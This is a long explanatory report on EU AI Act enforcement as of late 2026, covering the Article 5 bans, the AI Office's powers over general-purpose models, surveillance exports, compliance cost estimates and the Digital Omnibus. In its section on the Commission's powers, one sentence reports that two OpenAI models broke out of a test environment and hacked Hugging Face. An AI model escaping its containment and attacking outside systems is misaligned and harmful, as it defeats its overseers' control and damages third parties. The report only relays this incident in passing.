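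The main reason is that authorities had been able to use their full powers for only four months, and some countries had no authority to use them. Breaches are also hard to detect. Employees, for example, may not know that software is rating their mood. When a breach is discovered, a data protection authority can often act under the GDPR, which it has applied since 2018 and whose terms the courts have clarified. Under Article 5, it would have to defend an untested ban against a company with a great deal to lose.

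The bans may have had some effect even without fines. Czech police switched off their system at Prague airport without being fined, and some companies have probably dropped products that would now be illegal. But nobody has counted these cases, and companies whose products might be banned have so far had little reason to fear a fine.

### The Commission's powers over AI models

Most reports that AI Act enforcement began in August 2026 refer to the rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, not to the bans. Since 2 August the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these rules by demanding documents, testing models and fining providers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff. A few days before the powers took effect, OpenAI confirmed that two of its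 models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

| | Article 5 bans | Rules on general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| What they cover | Particular practices, whatever model is behind them | The models themselves, including their safety and documentation |
| Main enforcer | National authorities | The AI Office |
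| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Enforcement powers since | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Known action by December 2026 | None | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |

The Digital Omnibus on AI made the AI Office responsible for some AI systems as well, chiefly those whose provider also developed the underlying model. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the office's enforcement now extends to prohibited practices. The enforcement procedure is still being developed, and the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) responds to a draft of it. If the bans on sexual deepfakes had applied during the Grok affair, the AI Office would probably have been responsible for enforcing them, because xAI makes both the model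 and the chatbot.

### What European companies may sell abroad

Article 5 restricts sales only on the EU market. A French company may therefore develop software that guesses people's sexual orientation from their faces and sell it to a non-EU police force, as long as nobody uses the software or its results in the EU. The ban might apply if the company ran the software from Paris on the customer's behalf, because it could then count as a deployer located in the EU.

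In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to apply the bans to EU-based providers that sell prohibited systems outside the EU, but negotiators dropped the proposal. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position paper with Amnesty International and other groups, accuses such companies of "profiting from human rights violations abroad".

Amnesty International's *Out of Control* (2020) found that three European companies had made sales of this kind. The French company Morpho, now Idemia, won a contract in 2015 to supply facial recognition to the Shanghai police. Sweden's Axis Communications supplied cameras for police surveillance in China, and the Dutch company Noldus sold emotion recognition software to Chinese universities and public security bodies. Noldus replied that its software was a research tool unsuited to mass surveillance. The AI Act, which came later, would not have prevented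 these sales.

The EU controls some exports of surveillance technology through its 2021 regulation on dual-use goods. Even if a product is not on the control list, an exporter needs a licence for it if the authorities warn that the buyer may use it for repression. An exporter that knows of such a use must report it. But these rules cover only products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunications systems. Facial recognition may qualify in some cases, but a manufacturer can often argue that its product was not specially designed for covert surveillance because it also has ordinary uses, such as opening office doors.

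The gap has a legal reason, since most of Article 5 rests on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, while exports belong to trade policy. But the gap is still hard to defend morally. If a practice violates human dignity by its nature, as the Commission says, it does so in Kampala as much as in Paris. The EU accepts this reasoning for instruments of torture and bans the export of gallows and electric chairs, which have no harmless use. A system built to infer sexual orientation from faces could reasonably join that list. Live facial recognition is a harder case, because companies may sell it to the police even within the EU.

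### Chinese cameras in Europe

Chinese companies sell surveillance technology to democracies as well as dictatorships. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) found that they supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries, compared with 32 for American companies. Uganda bought a camera network from Huawei for $126 million, and its police confirmed in 2020 that they had used it to find people who took part in protests after the arrest of an opposition candidate.

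Huawei supplied facial recognition for cameras in a park near the railway station in Como, Italy. The Italian data protection authority found in 2020 that the city had no legal basis for using it. The AI Act's ban on live identification would not have stopped Huawei from selling the system.

The Act is stricter where it prohibits a product's function. In 2023 the trade publication IPVM reported that the Chinese manufacturer Dahua was selling cameras in Europe that could classify people by skin colour. A company that sells such a camera today for inferring people's race breaches Article 5(1)(g), even if no customer ever turns the function on.

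But the Act's rules do not depend on what a manufacturer does elsewhere. The United States restricted exports to Hikvision and Dahua in 2019 over their role in the repression of Uyghurs. Under the AI Act, both can sell lawful cameras in Europe on the same terms as the Swedish company Axis. European buyers who object have to act on their own, as the European Parliament did in 2021 when it voted to remove Hikvision's thermal cameras from its buildings.

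### Who buys Chinese facial recognition

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by Beraja and colleagues, covers 1,636 AI export deals with 136 importing countries, according to *Wired*'s report on the study. Chinese companies made 250 of these deals and American companies 215. Facial recognition accounted for 201 of the Chinese deals (about four-fifths) and 128 of the American ones (about three-fifths).

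The researchers found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy this technology from China. They found no such pattern for AI from the United States, or for other advanced technologies from China. These governments were especially likely to buy in years of domestic unrest, a pattern similar to that of police departments within China. The purchases also coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions.

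The comparison with other Chinese exports is the strongest part of the study. If autocracies bought Chinese facial recognition only because they trade more with China, they should also buy more of its other advanced technologies. The study cannot show that the cameras weakened any country's institutions, because a government may buy them when it is already becoming more repressive. It also omits secret purchases and counts deals regardless of size, so a trial at one airport can count as much as a network covering a capital city.

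European exporters could cite the Chinese lead to argue against stricter controls, since a government that cannot buy from Axis or Idemia can buy from Hikvision. That is probably true for ordinary cameras, and an EU export ban would do little to reduce surveillance in the countries that buy them. But it would stop European companies from contributing to that surveillance, and preventing European involvement is also the main purpose of the ban on exporting electric chairs.

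## Whether strict regulation costs Europe competitiveness

European business leaders and many politicians say that the AI Act holds Europe back while American and Chinese companies pull ahead. Their argument has four premises:

1. The AI Act imposes large costs.
2. These costs slow European companies more than their foreign rivals.
3. This explains much of Europe's gap with the United States and China.
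4. Looser rules would therefore narrow the gap.

People who argue that strict regulation makes Europe less competitive usually mean the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as documentation and risk management. The cost of the Article 5 bans is a separate and much smaller question.

### What the bans cost

The bans take few products off the market, because much of the technology they affect, including live facial recognition, still has lawful buyers in Europe. The businesses that lose their whole market are mostly apps that generate fake nude images of people and companies that scrape faces from the internet, and few people expect these to contribute much to Europe's economy.

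Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, wrote the EU's best-known report on competitiveness. In a speech in September 2025, he said that the Act's bans had taken effect without major complications, but he called for a pause before its duties for high-risk AI systems began.

Companies have to check whether their products fall under a ban, and vague terms such as "unrelated context" make that check more expensive for banks and insurers. None of the main cost estimates lists this expense separately.

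### From €6,000 to €30 billion

Estimates of the cost of complying with the high-risk duties differ enormously, although most rely on the same research. In late 2020 the Brussels research institute CEPS and two consultancies carried out the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* for the European Commission. They listed the tasks a developer would have to do for one AI system, from checking the training data to testing for security flaws, and estimated how many minutes each would take. At €32 an hour, the work came to about €11,000 a year. Outside services, extra data and a part-time employee raised the total to €29,277, or 17 per cent of the €170,000 they estimated a typical system was worth.

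That figure applies to a developer who does none of this work already. After allowing for existing good practice, the researchers expected the cost to fall to 11 per cent by 2025. The European Commission's *Impact assessment* gave an even lower estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 per system for the developer, plus €5,000 to €8,000 a year for the user. It left out the cost of a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff considered it misleading to include this cost because most companies that make AI already have such a system. The Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave an early version of the assessment a negative opinion.

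The Center for Data Innovation (2021), a think tank critical of the Act, used the same research to estimate a cost of more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) replied that the think tank had probably applied the study's 17 per cent figure to all AI investment in Europe over five years. But the duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10 per cent of the total, and many companies already do part of the work. With both corrections, the study's upper figures for 2021 to 2025 add up to about €2.4 billion.

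The assumed 10 per cent is the weakest number in this calculation. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, challenged it in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* because the Act defines high-risk systems so broadly. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* classifies 628 German AI start-ups by their riskiest product and describes the Act's impact as "broader than often assumed". In an earlier study of 106 AI systems used in companies, the institute rated 18 per cent as high-risk and could not classify another 40 per cent. At 18 per cent, the five-year total would be about €4.4 billion. If all the unclassified systems were also high-risk, it would be about €14 billion, still less than half the headline figure.

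| Estimate | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | €6,000–7,000 per system for the developer | Developers follow good practice and have a quality management system |
| Support study, technical duties | €29,277 a year per €170,000 system | The developer does none of the work already |
| Support study, management system and certification | €193,000–330,050 once, then €71,400 a year | A firm with 100 employees starts from nothing |
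| Center for Data Innovation | More than €30 billion by 2025 | The duties add 17 per cent to all AI spending |
| Support study's data with both corrections | About €2.4 billion over the same five years | One system in ten is high-risk |

### A firm with 20 employees

Suppose a firm with 20 employees sells software that sorts job applications, which is a high-risk use. The support study provides a formula for small firms:

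*Total cost = fixed costs + variable costs × (number of employees ÷ 100)*

The table leaves out the outside audits included in the study because the AI Act lets the provider of this kind of software assess its own product. It assumes that the firm has no quality management system yet. The last cost combines the Commission's low estimate for the technical duties with the study's high one.

| Cost in the first year | Low | High |
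|---|---|---|
| Setting up a quality management system | €48,060 | €96,060 |
| Setting up an information security system | €18,000 | €18,000 |
| Training staff and documenting the procedures | €2,240 | €2,240 |
| Documenting the product | €6,000 | €18,000 |
| One employee to keep everything up to date | €62,400 | €62,400 |
| Data checks, testing and records for one system | €6,000 | €29,277 |
| Total | €142,700 | €225,977 |

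If the firm has a turnover of €2 million, it would spend 7 to 11 per cent of that turnover on compliance in the first year and roughly half as much in later years. That could decide whether a young company survives. The firm would pay €7,100 to €11,300 per employee, compared with €1,900 to €3,200 for a larger firm with 100 employees and the same product.

A firm that already has a quality management system would pay much less, about €35,000 to €71,000 by the same method. This estimate leaves out the extra employee because such a firm already pays for that work.

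These figures could be too low, because experts told the researchers that €32 an hour was not a realistic wage for AI specialists, and the study leaves out the income a firm loses by launching later. They could also be too high, since the Act allows small firms simpler documentation.

Industry groups often quote a cost of €319,000. Wondrasek's *What EU AI Act Compliance Actually Costs an SMB* traces the figure to a statement by the European Round Table for Industry, which represents large companies. The figure matches the support study's upper estimate for a 50-person firm that has no quality management system and pays for outside audits. A company that only adds a purchased chatbot to its website does not face comparable costs. The first premise is therefore true of a minority of firms, mainly small ones that make high-risk products, but false of most others.

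### What happened after the GDPR

The high-risk duties have not started to apply, so nobody can yet measure how they affect companies. The closest precedent is the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018.

The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in European and American technology companies before and after that date. In their first estimates, published in 2018, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell 17.6 per cent relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell 39.6 per cent. The data covered only the first months, when investors may have been waiting to see how the authorities would apply the law.

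Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared because of the GDPR, and the number of new ones fell by half. Most of the apps that left had few users, so their loss did little harm. The drop in new apps matters more, because developers can't predict which apps will become popular, so fewer attempts lead to fewer successes. In the researchers' model, users' benefit from apps falls by about a third in the long run.

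Using records from a large cloud provider, Mert Demirer and colleagues found that two years after the GDPR took effect, European firms stored 26 per cent less data than comparable American ones and did 15 per cent less computing. They estimate that the law made data about 20 per cent more expensive. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that data make up only a small share of most firms' costs, so total production costs rose by just 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. It also cites a study by Frey and Presidente in which technology companies' profits fell by 2.1 per cent, with small firms bearing most of the cost.

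These findings apply only partly to the AI Act. The GDPR covers almost every organisation that handles personal data, whereas the high-risk duties cover a limited list of uses. Some of the losses were also intended. A law that makes it harder to collect data without a good reason should lead firms to store less of it, and little is lost when an app that depended on selling its users' locations disappears. The studies measure the losses to firms but not the value of the privacy people gained.

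The uneven burden is the result most likely to recur, because fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms under any law. It also answers an objection to the second premise. An American company with a large legal department can spread the cost over many more customers than a start-up in Lyon that sells only in France, even though foreign companies that sell in Europe have to obey the AI Act too and get no direct advantage from it there.

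The direct evidence about the AI Act is mainly what companies say. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that in a survey taken before the Act was adopted, 16 per cent of AI start-ups said they would consider giving up AI or leaving the EU. ActuIA, a French magazine about AI, puts the sample at 113 start-ups. A company that moved abroad would still be subject to the Act if it sold its product in Europe, so some of these answers probably expressed annoyance more than a plan.

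For *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (2025), Hacker, Kilian and Costas interviewed companies and civil society groups and held a workshop with 15 participants. Most companies supported the Act's aims and its risk-based approach. They complained about overlapping laws, repeated paperwork and a lack of guidance, and some interviewees described longer development times, sceptical investors and firms avoiding high-risk products. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study. The study can show how the Act might slow companies down, but it included too few interviews to show how often this happens.

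American companies have also withheld products from Europe. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) mentions that Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. That uncertainty had at least as much to do with the GDPR as with the AI Act, because Meta wanted to train its models on Europeans' social media posts. Withholding a model protects European rivals from competition for a while, but deprives other European companies of a useful tool.

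### Capital, energy and 27 markets

In his September 2024 report, *The future of European competitiveness*, Draghi blames regulation, citing around 100 technology laws in the EU and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. But he gives at least as much weight to other causes.

Europe's competitiveness also depends on capital, energy prices and how fragmented its market is. European households save more than American ones, yet little of the money reaches young companies. Almost 30 per cent of the start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion later moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, and European companies pay two to three times as much for it as American ones. A company that expands from Texas to Ohio keeps its language and most of its contracts, while one that expands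 from Portugal to Poland has to deal with different tax, labour and company law. Draghi estimated that the EU needs extra investment of €750 billion to €800 billion a year.

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), the legal scholar Anu Bradford attributes Europe's weakness in technology to a fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws combined with a fear of failure, and immigration policies that attract too little talent. Her best argument is that Google, Amazon and Facebook already dominated the European market when the GDPR took effect, and the AI Act came later still.

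Investment figures support her. According to *An Analysis of European Data and AI Regulations for Automotive Organizations* (2024), companies and investors put $7 billion into AI in Germany between 2013 and 2022, compared with $250 billion in the United States. That is a gap of about nine to one per person, and it predates the AI Act. The United Kingdom has no AI Act, yet it received only $4.5 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $109 billion in the United States, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The British comparison is imperfect because the country kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and many of its companies sell to EU customers.

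Bradford's timing argument shows that digital regulation did not open the gap, but it does not rule out that regulation helps keep it open. A country that fell behind for lack of capital can make catching up harder by adding fixed costs for its smallest companies. Bradford and Draghi also disagree less than the political debate suggests, since both consider the fragmented market a major cause, and badly coordinated rules are part of that fragmentation. A single European AI law could help if it replaced 27 national ones, though much less if 27 sets of authorities interpreted it differently.

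The economists Yann Coatanlem and Oliver Coste argue that the high cost of dismissing staff discourages large European companies from risky projects, most of which fail. If they are right, strict employment rules make Europe less competitive in technology, and repealing the AI Act would not solve that problem.

### Who leads in late 2026

As of December 2026, the most capable public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and no European company makes a model that competes with theirs. The best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese, and they trail the American models by some months.

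Three former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral, Europe's best-known AI company, in France in April 2023. According to the business blog Mean CEO, Mistral was valued at $14 billion within 29 months but still needed a partnership with Microsoft to reach customers. European law therefore did not prevent the start-up from growing very fast, although its American rivals grew faster, with far more money.

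The blog also quotes a Mistral policy paper of April 2026 that puts Europe's share of the world's venture capital at 5 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the United States and about 40 per cent for China. Draghi used the same percentages in 2024, so they describe an earlier period, and they cover all venture capital, not just AI. AI takes nearly half of the world's venture capital, according to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025), so the imbalance matters more now.

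Newer European figures are hard to interpret because a few huge deals dominate them. According to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), IT infrastructure received 65 per cent of the AI venture capital recorded for Europe in 2025, but most of that came from a single entry in the data. In EU member states alone, the share was 28 per cent, and the figures show no rebound above the 2021 level.

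Compliance costs can hardly explain why Europe lacks a leading model. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo on an earlier version of the rules for general-purpose models, assumed that making one model comply would take five full-time employees three months, plus some outside evaluation. Developers spend hundreds of millions on the chips and engineers for such a model. The claim that compliance costs hurt competitiveness is therefore weakest for the models that dominate the public debate, and more plausible for small companies that build specialised products on top of them.

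### Does China gain by regulating less?

China requires official approval before new chatbots launch, yet Chinese developers lead in downloadable models. This makes China a poor example of success through light regulation.

Chinese companies do benefit from a state that buys their products and shares its data with them. Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman examined this advantage in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023). A company that supplies facial recognition to the police often gets access to huge amounts of surveillance video, which it can use to train its software. It can then also use the resulting algorithms in products for commercial customers, such as shops or office buildings.

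To separate the value of the data from the value of having a large customer, the researchers compared the software that companies released before and after their first police contract. They distinguished between police agencies with many surveillance cameras, which had more data to share, and agencies with few. They also used contracts with other public bodies as a control, because any government contract brings money and prestige. Companies with data-rich police contracts went on to develop significantly more commercial software than those with data-poor ones, a difference that money alone should not have produced.

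The evidence supports only part of the claim that China gains by regulating less. Weak limits on police surveillance help Chinese facial recognition companies because the surveillance produces data they can use. Europe gives up some of that benefit by restricting live identification, and this may be the largest economic cost of the bans. But the Chinese companies' advantage came from government contracts and data, so cutting paperwork alone would not create it.

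The result also applies only to facial recognition. Video of pedestrians is of little use for training a language model, so police contracts cannot explain China's success with chatbots. A state can share valuable data without street surveillance. The EU plans to open health records to researchers and companies from 2029, under safeguards. If that works, European medical AI could benefit much as Chinese facial recognition did.

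### From "stop the clock" to the Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission in an open letter to pause the AI Act's main duties for two years. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be no pause, but the Commission proposed one four months later.

Draghi's speech had increased the pressure, but there was also a practical problem. The technical standards that explain how to meet the high-risk duties were late, and so were many of the national authorities. On 19 November 2025 the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would have started the duties once standards or other guidance were ready, or on set final dates if they were not. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) warned that the uncertain timing could make the law more complicated.

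The Parliament and the Council instead chose fixed dates, in December 2027 and August 2028, and reached agreement on 7 May 2026. According to Cooley, an American law firm, they adopted the final text on 29 June, about five weeks before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

The hardest dispute was over machinery. EDRi and eight other civil society groups describe intense pressure from industry and the German government to take industrial AI out of the Act's high-risk rules. The two institutions agreed to do this for machinery, which is now mostly covered by its own safety law, but not for toys or medical devices. The original eight bans remained, alongside the two new ones.

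The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that the proposal would save €297 million to €433 million a year.

| Measure in the proposal | Estimated saving per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the high-risk duties until standards exist | €68–204 million | Adopted, with fixed dates |
| End companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | About €223 million | Adopted in a milder form |
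| Extend relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones | €2.5 million | Adopted |
| Move some supervision to the AI Office | €3.7 million, for public authorities | Adopted, with exceptions such as policing and finance |
| Stop registering systems whose providers consider them exempt from the high-risk duties | €148,500 | Rejected; a simpler registration remains |

At least half of the expected savings come from relaxing the duty to train staff, which the Commission estimated, on thin evidence, to cost €1,000 per company. Its estimate for the delay is only slightly better supported. The Commission assumed that missing standards would raise compliance costs by 34 per cent, the average from a survey of companies. That average seems to include the 40 per cent of companies that gave no figure, as if they expected no increase. Without them, it would be about 57 per cent.

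Even so, the savings are tiny compared with the extra investment Draghi called for, which is more than 1,700 times the Commission's upper estimate. In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), the European Commission promised savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 from the whole digital package, which included the AI proposal. The main difficulty for the fourth premise is that looser rules may help some small companies survive but cannot supply the capital or cheap electricity that Europe lacks.

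The Omnibus gave industry the delay it most wanted, but the delay for the Annex III uses was 16 months rather than the two years companies had asked for. The law firm Cooley calls the Omnibus "targeted relief, not a general reset" and advises clients to keep preparing. Companies also wanted less overlap with other digital laws, but the Omnibus did little about that except for machinery.

The civil society groups urged the Parliament to reject the whole law, which they call a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". They object that the Commission relied heavily on talks with industry and did not produce a robust impact assessment. They also consider the two new bans rushed, because the Act already provides for a yearly review of Article 5. Providers that exempt themselves from the high-risk duties no longer have to publish their reasons, which makes mistakes and abuses harder to find.

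Their most practical objection is to the exemption for systems already on the market when the duties begin. The firm with 20 employees could launch its recruitment software in November 2027 and avoid most of the €143,000 to €226,000, while a more careful competitor that launched the following January would have to pay. The exemption therefore gives firms a reason to rush out products that the legislature considered risky. The incentive is limited, though, because a significant design change ends the exemption and software that never changes soon becomes outdated.

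Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) criticises the delay on economic grounds, arguing that the AI Act could reduce Europe's dependence on American suppliers if the EU also reformed its capital markets, and that postponing the rules weakens Europe's ability to set global standards. Less dependence is possible, but buyers would have to value compliance enough to choose a European product over a better American one, and there is little evidence yet that they do.

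The Commission has begun a wider review of its digital laws, the Digital Fitness Check, to examine their combined effect on competitiveness. It plans to evaluate the AI Act itself in 2029. By then the high-risk duties will have applied to Annex III uses for a little over a year, and economists may be able to study their effects as they studied the GDPR's.
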